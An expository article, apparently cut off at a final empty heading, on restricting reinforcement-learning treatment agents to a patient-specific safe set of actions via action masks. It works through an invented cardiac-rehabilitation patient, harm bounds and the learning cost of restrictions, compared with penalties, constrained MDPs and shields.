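# Limiting an adaptive treatment agent to a safe set of actions chosen from a patient's baseline assessment

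## What it means to limit an adaptive agent's choices

An adaptive treatment agent is a computer program that repeatedly chooses a treatment and shifts its choices towards whatever has worked. It may set a drug dose, the strength of an electrical stimulator or the intensity of an exercise session. Such agents commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own choices instead of from examples labelled with the right answer. An agent that learns by trying things will sometimes try something harmful. One safeguard is to examine each patient before the agent starts and use the results to limit the agent to options judged safe for that patient.

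Mrs Adler, an invented patient, is 62 and starts cardiac rehabilitation six weeks after a heart attack. Her clinic offers ten exercise intensities on a stationary bicycle. Level 1 is set at 35 per cent of her heart-rate reserve, the gap between her resting and peak heart rates. Each further level adds 5 percentage points, so level 10 is set at 80 per cent. Before the programme begins, she takes a graded exercise test on a bicycle. Her heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 140 at peak, which puts the target for level 1 at 88 beats and for level 10 at 124. At 118 beats, the electrocardiogram shows the first signs of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The clinic requires targets to be at least ten beats below that point, so she can use only levels 1 to 6, the highest of which has a target of 108 beats.

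Mrs Adler is made up, but the procedure is ordinary. *Optimizing Outcomes in Cardiac Rehabilitation* (Taylor, Bonikowske and Olson, 2021) lists peak exercise capacity and the ischaemia threshold among the measurements programmes use to set intensity. The ten levels are the agent's *action set*, the exercise test is the *baseline assessment*, and levels 1 to 6 are Mrs Adler's *safe set*.

### Two sessions

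On Monday the agent receives a *state*, the numbers that describe her at that moment: resting pulse, blood pressure, last night's sleep, and her record so far. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a state into a probability for each option. The agent draws level 4, which is its *action*. The next morning the clinic gives a score from 0 to 10 for how much of the session she completed and how well she has recovered. This score, the *reward*, is 6. It is a little higher than the agent estimated, so the agent makes level 4 more likely in states like Monday's.

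By Wednesday the state has changed. Mrs Adler slept badly and her resting pulse is up. Level 4 has the best record, but the agent picks level 5, partly because it has no data on how she responds to it. This is called *exploration*. Level 5 earns a 4, so her morning is slightly worse, but the agent has learned something about her response to that level. Level 8 might have been more informative, but the agent can't try it because it is outside the safe set.

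Boecking and Philipp (2020), in *Recommending safe actions by learning from sub-optimal demonstrations*, cast rehabilitation in just these terms, with the patient's clinical condition as the state and a therapy activity as the action. (They lacked enough clinical data to test their method on patients, and tested it on a car-racing game.)

An agent of the full kind looks beyond the next morning. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

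$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks. If a hard Monday leaves her exhausted on Wednesday, that exhaustion counts against choosing the hard Monday. If choices had no such after-effects, the problem would be a *bandit*, named after the slot machine, with several levers whose payouts are unknown and where pulling one doesn't affect the next pull. A *contextual bandit* uses the state to choose but still considers only the near-term reward.

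### The action mask

The mechanism that holds the agent to the safe set is an *action mask*. Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives action $a$ in state $s$, and $A_x$ for the safe set of a patient whose baseline assessment gave the findings $x$. The masked policy is

$$\pi_x(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in A_x}\pi(b\mid s)} & \text{if } a\in A_x\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

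Suppose there are three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the assessment excludes the first. Its probability becomes 0. The other two add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps their ratio at three to two. If the assessment excludes every option, the formula divides by zero, and the clinic needs a *fallback action*, a treatment agreed beforehand for that case. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula, but its safe set depends on the current state and can change from step to step, while $A_x$ depends only on the baseline assessment.

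In software, the mask usually acts one stage earlier, on the raw scores that a neural network produces for each option. A standard function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) replace the score of a forbidden option with a large negative number such as −100,000,000. If four options each have a probability of 0.25 and the third is forbidden, their probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

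They also worked out how masking affects learning. Without a mask, when the agent takes the first of the four options and earns a reward of 1, the update raises that option's score in proportion to 0.75 and lowers each of the other three in proportion to 0.25. With the third option masked, the update is 0.67 up for the chosen option, 0.33 down for each of the other two permitted options, and zero for the masked one. So the agent learns nothing about a masked option. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), a paper on factory planning, points out that a permitted option loses score when it turns out badly, while a masked one keeps its score. After a run of poor sessions at levels 4 and 5, a masked level 9 may well have a higher raw score than either.

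The mask therefore has to stay on after training. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, using a mask that blocked most illegal moves, and then removed the mask. On the largest map, the average score fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents attempted about 150 illegal selections in games of at most 200 steps. Training with a mask does not teach an agent to avoid the blocked actions. The mechanism would be the same in a clinic, where those actions could harm patients.

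A mask puts a hard limit on the agent's choices but not on the patient's outcomes. Mrs Adler could still fall ill at level 3. The mathematics of the harm bound addresses how much harm is still possible within the set.

### Penalties

An alternative is to leave all ten levels open and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters, writes the penalised reward as $r-\beta\max(h,0)$, where $h$ measures how far the patient (or robot) is past the limit and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent then trades safety against performance within a single objective, and the result depends on $\beta$.

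Suppose level 9 gives Mrs Adler an average reward of 8, with a 2 per cent chance per session of a dangerous heart rhythm, and level 4 gives 5.5 with practically no risk. If each dangerous rhythm carries a penalty of 100 points, level 9 is worth 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 6, and the agent chooses it. The penalty must exceed 125 for the agent to choose level 4, or 250 if the true risk is 1 per cent. The penalty needed therefore depends on a risk that nobody knows in advance and that the agent learns by causing the dangerous rhythm.

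A very large penalty can enforce the limit more closely but interfere with learning. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training under constraints, smooth penalties typically match the original constraint exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients make learning noisier and can leave the agent overly conservative. On the smallest map in Huang and Ontañón's game, agents reached the full score of 40 with a penalty of 0.01 per illegal move and 30 with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 1, they made no illegal selections but harvested nothing. On the larger maps, no penalty tested raised the average score above 1, while masked agents reached 40 on every map.

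Zhao (2026), in a review of the field titled *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, concludes that a hard clinical exclusion should not be encoded only as a large negative reward, because optimisation can accept the penalty in exchange for other rewards. That seems right for options that a clinician would refuse however large the expected benefit. For milder harms, such as sore legs, the patient may want that kind of trade-off.

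### Caps on average harm

A second alternative keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a budget of its own. The agent maximises expected return subject to a ceiling on expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $c_t$ is the harm at step $t$ and $d$ the budget. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations in the field.

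A constraint on expected cost limits only the average, so harmless episodes (complete runs of the task) can offset catastrophic ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. The cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. The mean is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

They then measured five standard algorithms on simulated robots that steer around hazards. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. This range should be read with care, because in eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost also exceeded its cap, so the algorithm failed to meet its own goal. In the one combination that stayed within the cap, the algorithm CPO had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139, but it accomplished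 very little of its task.

The definition creates a further problem in treatment. The expectation averages over starting states as well as chance, and in a clinic the starting states are patients. If 5 patients in 100 have a heart like Mrs Adler's and the agent harms each of them once, the average is 0.05 harms per patient, which a cap of 0.1 permits. A safe set chosen for each patient does not average risk across patients in this way.

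Wachi and colleagues also describe a much stricter form, in which the cost must stay below a threshold at every step with probability 1, and name medical treatment as one of its uses. If the cost marks whether an option lies outside the patient's safe set, an action mask satisfies this form by construction.

### Shields

A *shield* is a runtime check on what the agent proposes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions, which amounts to an action mask, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements it as a yes/no mask at every step. A shield placed after the agent checks the proposed action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Only the second arrangement is a real alternative to masking, and the word "shield" alone doesn't specify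 which of the two a paper means.

If the agent proposes level 8 for Mrs Adler, something has to take its place. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish *replacement*, which substitutes a random safe action or a fixed failsafe, from *projection*, which substitutes the nearest safe action. All of these keep her off levels 7 to 10, but they do not give her the same treatment. Early on, an agent that knows nothing may choose all ten levels with equal probability. Her chances in a session are then:

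| Type of limit | Level 1 | Levels 2–5, each | Level 6 | Levels 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Replacement, random safe level | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Replacement, always level 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Projection, nearest safe level | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

Projection would put her at the most strenuous permitted level in half of her sessions, where a mistake in the exercise test would do the most harm. The first two rows agree only because the starting probabilities are equal. If they were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first option were excluded, random replacement would give the remaining two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while the mask would give them 0.6 and 0.4.

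Krasowski and colleagues compared all three families on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. They found that all three kept the system safe, but that replacement, not masking, performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

Unlike a fixed list, a shield can also plan ahead from the current state. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The clinical equivalent would be a check that lowers Mrs Adler's ceiling on Wednesday because of Monday's session and a bad night, which her safe set, as the clinic defined it, does not do.

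### Two baselines, and two kinds of set

In medicine a baseline is a measurement taken before treatment, while in machine learning it is a method against which a new one is compared. The patients in *The Influence of Exercise Workload Progression Across 36 Sessions of Cardiac Rehabilitation* took a "baseline treadmill test" at intake. Tetteh and Fleming use the word for the algorithms they compare, and Zhao asks researchers to report "simple clinical baselines" next to a new policy. So "safe relative to baseline" could mean that Mrs Adler's exercise test permits the option, or that the agent does no worse on average than her physiotherapist would have done. The unambiguous terms are *baseline assessment* for the test and *reference policy* for the usual treatment used as a comparison.

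A safe set can also be fixed at the start or open to revision. A fixed set still excludes level 7 in week ten if the patient has become much fitter, and still allows level 6 if she has got worse. Taylor and colleagues note that later changes in the dose of heart-slowing drugs make intensities calculated from an earlier peak unreliable, so a fixed set can become outdated even if her heart has not changed. A revisable set starts small and widens as results come in, as in dose-finding studies.

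### Where the idea comes from

Clinicians have long used contraindications, which rule out a treatment for certain patients, and dose limits, which cap how much of it a patient receives. Myers, in *Considerations for the prescription of exercise and physical activity*, lists ischaemic and angina thresholds among the safety factors to consider before prescribing exercise. For hospital patients soon after a heart attack, the programme in *Effect of exercise rehabilitation training on cardiac function and quality of life* limited the pulse to 20 beats a minute above its resting rate. Some limits are more tentative. *Rehabilitation Progress in Patients Following Surgery* reports suggested ceilings of 150/90 for blood pressure and 4–5 METs (multiples of resting energy use) for effort after surgery for a torn aorta, but adds that no definitive recommendation exists.

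The other source of the idea is safe reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues trace discussion of risk in the field back to at least the 1990s, when part of the motive was that an agent confined to the relevant region learns faster. Hard guarantees became more pressing as researchers began applying learning agents to physical machines.

The two traditions have different grounds for calling an action "safe". In the strict engineering sense, the check may reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one, and Krasowski and colleagues say this requires a model covering everything relevant to safety in the system. Nobody has such a model of Mrs Adler, whose safe set rests on one exercise test and a ten-beat margin. It is therefore open to *assessment error* in both directions. Level 6 may be unsafe for her, or level 7 may be safe. Exercise tests are also noisy. For the breathing thresholds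 that some programmes use to set intensity, Taylor and colleagues report substantial differences between two consecutive tests of the same person, and high variation between the observers who read them.

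## How a fixed safe set bounds harm and what it costs in learning

A mask keeps Mrs Adler off levels 7 to 10, but she can still come to serious harm in two ways. The exercise test may have been wrong, so that her set includes a level that is unsafe for her. Or the test may have been right, but she is harmed at a level where the risk is small. Her chance of serious harm is at most the sum of the chances of these two events, whichever levels the agent chooses from the set.

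### The harm bound

Let $e$ be the share of patients whose safe set wrongly includes an unsafe option. An option counts as truly safe for a patient if it causes serious harm with probability at most $h$ at each decision, whatever has happened to her up to then. Over $T$ decisions,

$$P(\text{any serious harm})\le e+Th$$

To see why, suppose that every patient whose set is wrong comes to harm. These patients add at most $e$ to the overall chance of harm. For everyone else, all the options the agent can pick are truly safe, so the chance of harm at any one decision is at most $h$. The chance that at least one of $T$ events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of harm over $T$ decisions is at most $Th$ for these patients. The events don't have to be independent. Harm on Monday may make harm on Wednesday more likely, as long as Wednesday's risk stays at or below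 $h$.

With $e=0.02$, $h=0.001$ and $T=60$, the bound is 2 + 6 = 8 per cent, or at most 80 patients in 1,000. If decisions are independent and every misjudged patient still counts as harmed, the exact figure is 7.7 per cent, only 0.3 percentage points below the bound.

The bound doesn't depend on how the agent learns. It holds even if the agent is badly trained or picks levels at random, so a clinic can rely on it without understanding the neural network. The clinic needs only a working mask and accurate values for $e$ and $h$.

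If an agent with no mask tries five options equally often, and one of them causes serious harm 5 per cent of the time, it uses that option 12 times in 60 decisions. The chance that the option causes at least one serious harm is then $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46 per cent. This chance is the same if the agent learns from the first harm and never uses the option again. Doing so prevents only repeats, which lowers the average from 0.6 serious harms per patient to 0.46.

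The bound weakens as decisions accumulate. In the example, $Th$ exceeds $e$ after 20 decisions, and after 60 even a perfect exercise test would lower the bound only from 8 to 6 per cent. A device that makes a decision every hour reaches 1,000 decisions in six weeks. At the same $e$ and $h$, the bound is then 102 per cent, which is too high to guarantee anything. Keeping it at 8 per cent over 1,000 decisions would require an $h$ of 0.00006.

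In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of nearly the same form for treatment agents. They use hospital records to learn a region of patient states and treatments that past care covers. With probability at least $1-\delta-\beta$, a policy that meets their constraints stays inside the true region for all $H$ steps, where $\delta$ is the chance that the learned region is wrong and $\beta$ is the allowed risk of leaving the region over the whole course. Unlike $e$, $\delta$ applies to a single region shared by all patients, so if that region is wrong, it is wrong for everybody. An $e$ of 0.02 means that 2 patients in 100 have wrong sets. Coverage by past care doesn't guarantee safety, so they add separate limits on average harm.

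Their sample-size condition also looks like a mistake. With $\delta=0.01$ and a tolerance of 0.01, it requires only 16 records, while Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for estimating a proportion, gives about 23,000.

### A wrong assessment repeats

In the bound, $T$ multiplies $h$ but not $e$, because the clinic assesses each patient only once. The advantage and disadvantage of this can be seen by comparing two cases, each with 1,000 patients and 60 decisions per patient. In the first, there is a 2 per cent chance of error once per patient, at baseline. In the second, there is an independent 2 per cent chance of error at every decision. "Exposed" means that the agent could pick an unsafe option.

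| | Error made once | Fresh error each time |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ever exposed | 20 | 702 |
| Exposed decisions per exposed patient | 60 | 1.7 |
| Exposed decisions in total | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The total exposure is the same in both cases. The single assessment concentrates it on 20 people, who face the unsafe option at every session until someone notices, while fresh errors spread it over 70 per cent of the patients, most of whom face it once or twice. With fresh errors the bound would be $T(e+h)$, or 126 per cent in the example.

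Which pattern is worse depends on the harm. If one exposure can injure someone badly, the single assessment is far better, because 980 patients are out of danger whatever the agent does. If the harm builds up slowly, as with a strained joint, 60 exposures in one person may be worse than one or two in each of 700. Repeated harm is at least easier to notice, because a physiotherapist can see that the same patient keeps doing badly.

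Repeating the exercise test halfway through may not solve the problem. If the new result replaces the old one and its errors are independent, about 40 patients in 1,000 face an unsafe option at some point, each for half the course on average. If the clinic instead tests everyone twice at the start and admits only levels that pass both times, the error rate falls to 0.04 per cent. That figure also assumes independent errors, which is optimistic because a drug that hides ischaemia in the first test will probably hide it in the second. Requiring two passes also excludes more levels that are safe.

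### Safe steps into an unsafe state

The 8 per cent bound depends on a truly safe option being safe "whatever has happened to her up to then". Mrs Adler was rested when she took her test. Level 6 may carry a risk of 0.001 in that condition but 0.02 after three hard sessions in a row, even if each of those sessions was safe when the agent chose it and did her no harm. If she is that tired for ten of her 60 decisions, the sum becomes 0.02 + 50 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.02, and the bound rises to 27 per cent.

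Control theorists call the set of states to stay within the *viability kernel*. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) defines it as the set of starting states from which some sequence of actions can still satisfy the constraints. From any state outside it, every sequence of actions violates the constraints, so limiting the agent to a list of permitted actions cannot prevent a violation.

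In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) built a simulated world small enough to check completely. In one case, someone is thirsty, the available water is poisoned, and a program has two steps in which to bring water. Replacing the water takes one step. If the program uses the first step for a task of its own, nobody is harmed at that moment, but it can then only give poisoned water or miss the deadline. A check that accounted for later steps blocked this delay, while one that scored only immediate harm allowed it, which led to avoidable failures.

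The clinic can set the limit low enough that even the worst run of permitted sessions stays safe, but this excludes levels that would be fine for a rested patient. Alternatively, it can keep a rest day among the permitted actions and add a rule based on the patient's current state, but then the safe set is no longer fixed.

### Where the two numbers come from

The 8 per cent bound is reliable only if the values of $e$ and $h$ are, and both are hard to measure. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in $n$ trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. Supporting $e\le 0.02$ therefore takes about 150 patients with no wrong sets, and someone has to know by other means which options were safe for each patient. Supporting $h\le 0.001$ takes about 3,000 harmless decisions. Fifty patients with 60 sessions each would provide enough, but only if sessions in the same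 patient were independent. Even then, the result would be an average, whereas the bound requires $h$ to hold for every correctly assessed patient and every option in her set. Doubling $h$ to 0.002 raises the bound to 14 per cent.

These calculations suit observable harms, such as a dangerous heart rhythm. But "harm" can also mean that a treatment left a patient worse off than another treatment would have. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an invented example with four patients and two decisions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would have in half of all decisions. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and reduces that share to a quarter.

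Nobody can read such a rate off patient records, however many there are, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment. Li and colleagues fill the hole with an assumption about how strongly a patient's two possible outcomes go together. In the version with normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate of treatment $a$ relative to $a'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r'-r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

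where $r$ and $r'$ are the average outcomes, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ their standard deviations, $\Phi$ the normal distribution function, and $\rho$ the assumed correlation. Let the new treatment be better by 1 point on average, with both standard deviations equal to 2. If $\rho$ is 0, it leaves 36 per cent of patients worse off. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the figure is 13 per cent, and at 0.99 it is 0.02 per cent. The records would look identical in all three cases. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for $\rho$ and seeing whether the conclusion survives, which is sensible, but with a spread like this one it often won't. For a safe set, it seems better to define serious harm as an event that a clinician can observe.

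### What the limit costs

A stricter assessment lowers $e$ by excluding options. The clinic's ten-beat margin rules out level 7 for Mrs Adler. Suppose that level is actually safe for her and would score 5.8 on average, while her best permitted level scores 5.5. She then loses 0.3 points per session, or 18 points over 60 sessions, even if the agent finds her best permitted level on the first day. This loss is the *restriction gap*. She loses further points through the agent's trial and error.

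Write $\mu(a)$ for the average outcome of option $a$, $a^{\circ}$ for the best option that is truly safe for the patient, $a^{A}$ for the best option in her safe set, and $a_t$ for the agent's choice at decision $t$. Adding and subtracting $\mu(a^{A})$ splits the total loss exactly:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mu(a^{\circ})-\mu(a_t)\big]=T\big[\mu(a^{\circ})-\mu(a^{A})\big]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mu(a^{A})-\mu(a_t)\big]$$

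The first term on the right is $T$ times the restriction gap, and the remaining sum is the *regret* of learning inside the set. The gap adds the same amount in session 60 as in session 1, while regret per session shrinks as the agent learns.

Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, split the loss in the same way for a different purpose. Their example is a pharmacy that can't stock every drug and wants a small range with something close to the best for each customer. They bound the total loss over $N$ rounds by $C\sqrt{|A|\,N\log N}$, where $|A|$ is the number of drugs in stock and $C$ is a constant, plus $N$ times the average gap. The pharmacist would stock both a painkiller and an antibiotic to keep the gap small, but a clinic chooses its safe set to keep harm small and accepts whatever gap results.

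A cautious margin may remove a patient's best safe option. Zhou and Mannor note that when outcomes depend linearly on an option's features, the best option is always an extreme one, which on a scale of exercise intensities means the top or the bottom. If more effort always helps Mrs Adler a little more, her best safe level is the highest one that is truly safe, and the margin removes that level first. If her benefit flattens out around level 5, the margin does not reduce her benefit.

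### When a smaller set pays

Limiting the agent to fewer options leaves it less to learn, which can improve outcomes even apart from safety. The size of this benefit depends on how fast regret, the total loss compared with always choosing the best option, grows with the number of options. Averaging $n$ noisy outcomes shrinks the error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. An agent with $K$ options and $T$ decisions can try each option about $T/K$ times, so it can't reliably detect differences smaller than roughly $\sqrt{K/T}$. If it settles on an option that is worse by that much, it loses $T\times\sqrt{K/T}=\sqrt{KT}$ in total. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, cite this as the classical worst-case rate for bandits when $T$ is at least $K$. No algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor on every problem.

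Suppose an assessment cuts ten options to four and leaves a restriction gap of 0.05 per decision. With all constants set to one, the comparison is between $\sqrt{10T}$ and $\sqrt{4T}+0.05T$:

| Decisions | Ten options | Four options: regret + gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24.5 | 15.5 + 3.0 = 18.5 |
| 135 | 36.7 | 23.2 + 6.8 = 30.0 |
| 540 | 73.5 | 46.5 + 27.0 = 73.5 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 63.2 + 50.0 = 113.2 |

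The smaller set has the lower total until about 540 decisions, and its advantage is largest at about 135. For a cut from $K$ options to $k$ with gap $G$, the two totals are equal at $T=\big((\sqrt{K}-\sqrt{k})/G\big)^2$. Halving the gap to 0.025 raises this point to about 2,160 decisions, and doubling the gap to 0.1 lowers it to 135.

This compares two worst-case bounds, not the regret that any actual agent would have, so the figure of 540 shouldn't be taken seriously for a real clinic. The figure also depends on the constants in the bounds. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a standard lower bound whose constant is 1/8 when outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the averages can range widely enough. Replacing 1 with 1/8 on both sides lowers the crossover to about 8 decisions, but the formula doesn't apply there because 8 is fewer than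 the ten options. Whatever the constants, the loss from a positive gap grows in proportion to $T$ and regret grows more slowly, so a safe set with a positive gap always does worse eventually.

Regret also depends on the patient. When the options differ clearly, it eventually grows only with the logarithm of $T$. It is also lower when several options are equally good. Ji and colleagues prove that with $A$ equally good best options among $K$, worst-case average regret is of order $\frac{K-A}{\sqrt{KA}}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If five of ten levels suit Mrs Adler equally well, that is about a quarter of the figure for a single best level, so shortening the list reduces regret by much less. Their method draws a few options at random and learns only among those. This works on average, but they also show that any method with this guarantee must sometimes do much worse, with regret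 of order $\sqrt{T}$. In a clinic, the worse results would fall on patients whose random draw gave them a poor list.

A limit can help more in practice than these formulas imply. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a program that had to decide when to use a limited number of shut-offs. Without a mask, it had learned no effective policy after a million steps at any noise level tested. In *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), masked agents learned significantly faster than an unmasked one on a simulated steering task where the mask left 70 per cent of the action space open. The same paper also contains an example of a restriction gap, in which a standard unconstrained agent scored slightly better than one of the masked versions and almost always used actions outside the permitted set.

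A designer who doesn't know which limit will improve learning can try several. Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, run a group of learners side by side, each under a different restriction, and give more episodes to those that do well. The algorithm drops a learner only if it seems to have stopped improving, another has a better record, and a less restricted one remains. This guards against losing the best policy when a bad restriction is dropped. The group can include an unrestricted learner, which a safety limit forbids, and Mu and colleagues distinguish their restrictions from safety constraints. But every learner could work inside the patient's safe set, with one using levels 1 to 6, for example, and another only levels 3 to 5. The harm bound would still hold, and the narrower list could reduce regret somewhat.

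The case for a small set is strongest when the agent starts learning from scratch with each new patient. If it pools what it learns and patients respond alike, it reaches 540 decisions after only nine patients with 60 sessions each. After that, later patients still bear the restriction gap, and the small set gives them little benefit beyond safety.

### Learning under a mask

Pooling raises a further problem because patients have different safe sets. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) study a setting where the permitted actions change from episode to episode and the agent sees them before each episode starts. Each patient's course can be treated as an episode. Chen and Zhang prove that regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in a course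 and $K$ now the number of patients. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which every patient has the same action set.

So differing safe sets need not slow learning. But the guarantee depends on the strong assumption that all patients respond in the same way and differ only in their starting condition and permitted options. It also compares each patient with the best policy in her own set, so it excludes the restriction gap. The guarantee is informative only for very large numbers of patients. With 10 states, 6 levels and 36 sessions, the formula drops below the trivial bound $HK$ only after $SAH=2{,}160$ patients, even ignoring constants and logarithms, and the proof assumes at least 40,000 times as many.

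Announcing the set in advance matters a good deal for learning. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) prove in *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* that regret can grow as $\sqrt{T\,2^{A/2}}$, exponentially in the number of actions $A$, if the availability of actions follows its own random process. Regret grows at the ordinary rate if availability depends only on the current state and stage, as it does with a safe set fixed at baseline or a rule that lowers the ceiling whenever resting pulse is high.

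Many agents learn by *policy gradient*, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. Huang and Ontañón prove that this still works when a mask overrides the policy's choices. In any given state, the mask either leaves an option's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the usual policy gradient theorem applies, and the update is the true gradient of the masked policy. This guarantees the direction of each step, but not that the agent ends up at the best permitted option.

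The software has to use the masked probabilities both to choose a treatment and to update the agent. In the same strategy game, Huang and Ontañón tested agents that drew actions from the masked probabilities but updated with the unmasked ones. On the largest map, these agents needed 49 per cent of the training steps to solve the task, against 18 per cent with correct masking. A clinic that adds a filter to an existing agent could easily make this mistake, because the treatments would look normal.

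A mask also prevents a less visible problem that can arise when all the options are left open. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) considers an action that is wrong in every state the agent has visited so far but right in one it has yet to reach. Each bad experience lowers the action's score, and because the states share parameters, the score also falls where the action would be right. With $n$ actions, its probability there is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $K$ grows with training. In a dungeon game with 43 actions, the probability of going down a staircase while standing on one fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001, and the agent took more than 100 million frames to recover.

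The clinical parallel would be an agent that treats twenty frail patients, learns from their bad sessions to avoid level 8, and then rarely offers it to a fit patient who needs it. Individual masks avoid this problem because the frail patients never try level 8.

The fixed set also prevents the agent from learning about the actions it excludes. If the assessment wrongly ruled out level 7 for Mrs Adler, the agent can't discover the mistake from sessions at levels 1 to 6. A rising trend from level 4 to level 6 might suggest that level 7 would be better still, but this is an extrapolation about benefit, not evidence of safety. Nor can the size of her restriction gap be determined from her records. Data from patients with wider sets can supply some of the missing information, to the extent that those patients resemble her, but their sets are wider because their tests came out differently.

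### Learning the mask itself

An agent that can't correct a mask while restricted by it could perhaps learn to predict the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues used a correct mask to train an extra part of the network to predict which actions are valid. In the dungeon game, an agent trained with a mask alone scored 45.6, but dropped to −0.9 when it had to rely on its own predictions of validity. With the extra training, it scored 43.2 on predicted masks, and its predictions were 99 per cent accurate. This is a good result for a game, but errors in a predicted mask arise separately in each state. For patients, that would be closer to new errors at each decision, which affect most people, than to a single error that affects a few. The method also needs a correct mask for training, which the clinic lacks.

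*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that learns which actions to block instead of starting with a fixed safe set. After each step, the agent receives only a label recording whether the new situation breaks a rule, and it combines these labels with known logical constraints. This substantially reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them, and could hardly have done so, since the agent gets the labels for forbidden actions by taking them.

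*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) shows how many such mistakes are unavoidable in an idealised case. Whether an action is valid depends on a score, which is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. Each attempt reveals the exact score and so gives one equation for the weights. After $d$ independent equations, the agent knows all the weights and can tell whether any action is valid. An agent that never makes a mistake it could have foreseen from earlier attempts therefore makes at most $d$ mistakes. No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, where the expected loss is at least $\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,d-1\}$ over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps.

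Reboul and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the loss from learning the mask adds to the ordinary loss from learning rather than multiplying it. The worst case need not be typical. In some problems, the agent can collect most of an episode's reward first and try the doubtful action at the end, when little reward is left to lose. Their second algorithm searches for such opportunities.

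In software or engineering design, $d$ mistakes may be acceptable. In treatment, each mistake means that a patient received something unsafe, and a heart attack is just as severe if it happens in the last session. The need for an exact score is also an obstacle, because a harmless session at an unsafe level looks the same as a harmless session at a safe one. If an option causes serious harm 5 per cent of the time, there is a better than even chance that 12 uses in a row will cause none.

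One of their experiments does resemble a baseline assessment. They gave the agent the mask from an earlier task and a limit on how far the new mask could differ from it. The agent then began with many actions already certified as valid or invalid, and its regret fell sharply, with tighter limits reducing it more. A good exercise test would likewise settle most levels for Mrs Adler, leaving only a few near the boundary in doubt. Dose-finding trials and safe bandit methods explore that boundary by starting from doses that are probably safe and moving outwards in small steps.

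## Safe sets that widen as patients respond: dose-finding methods

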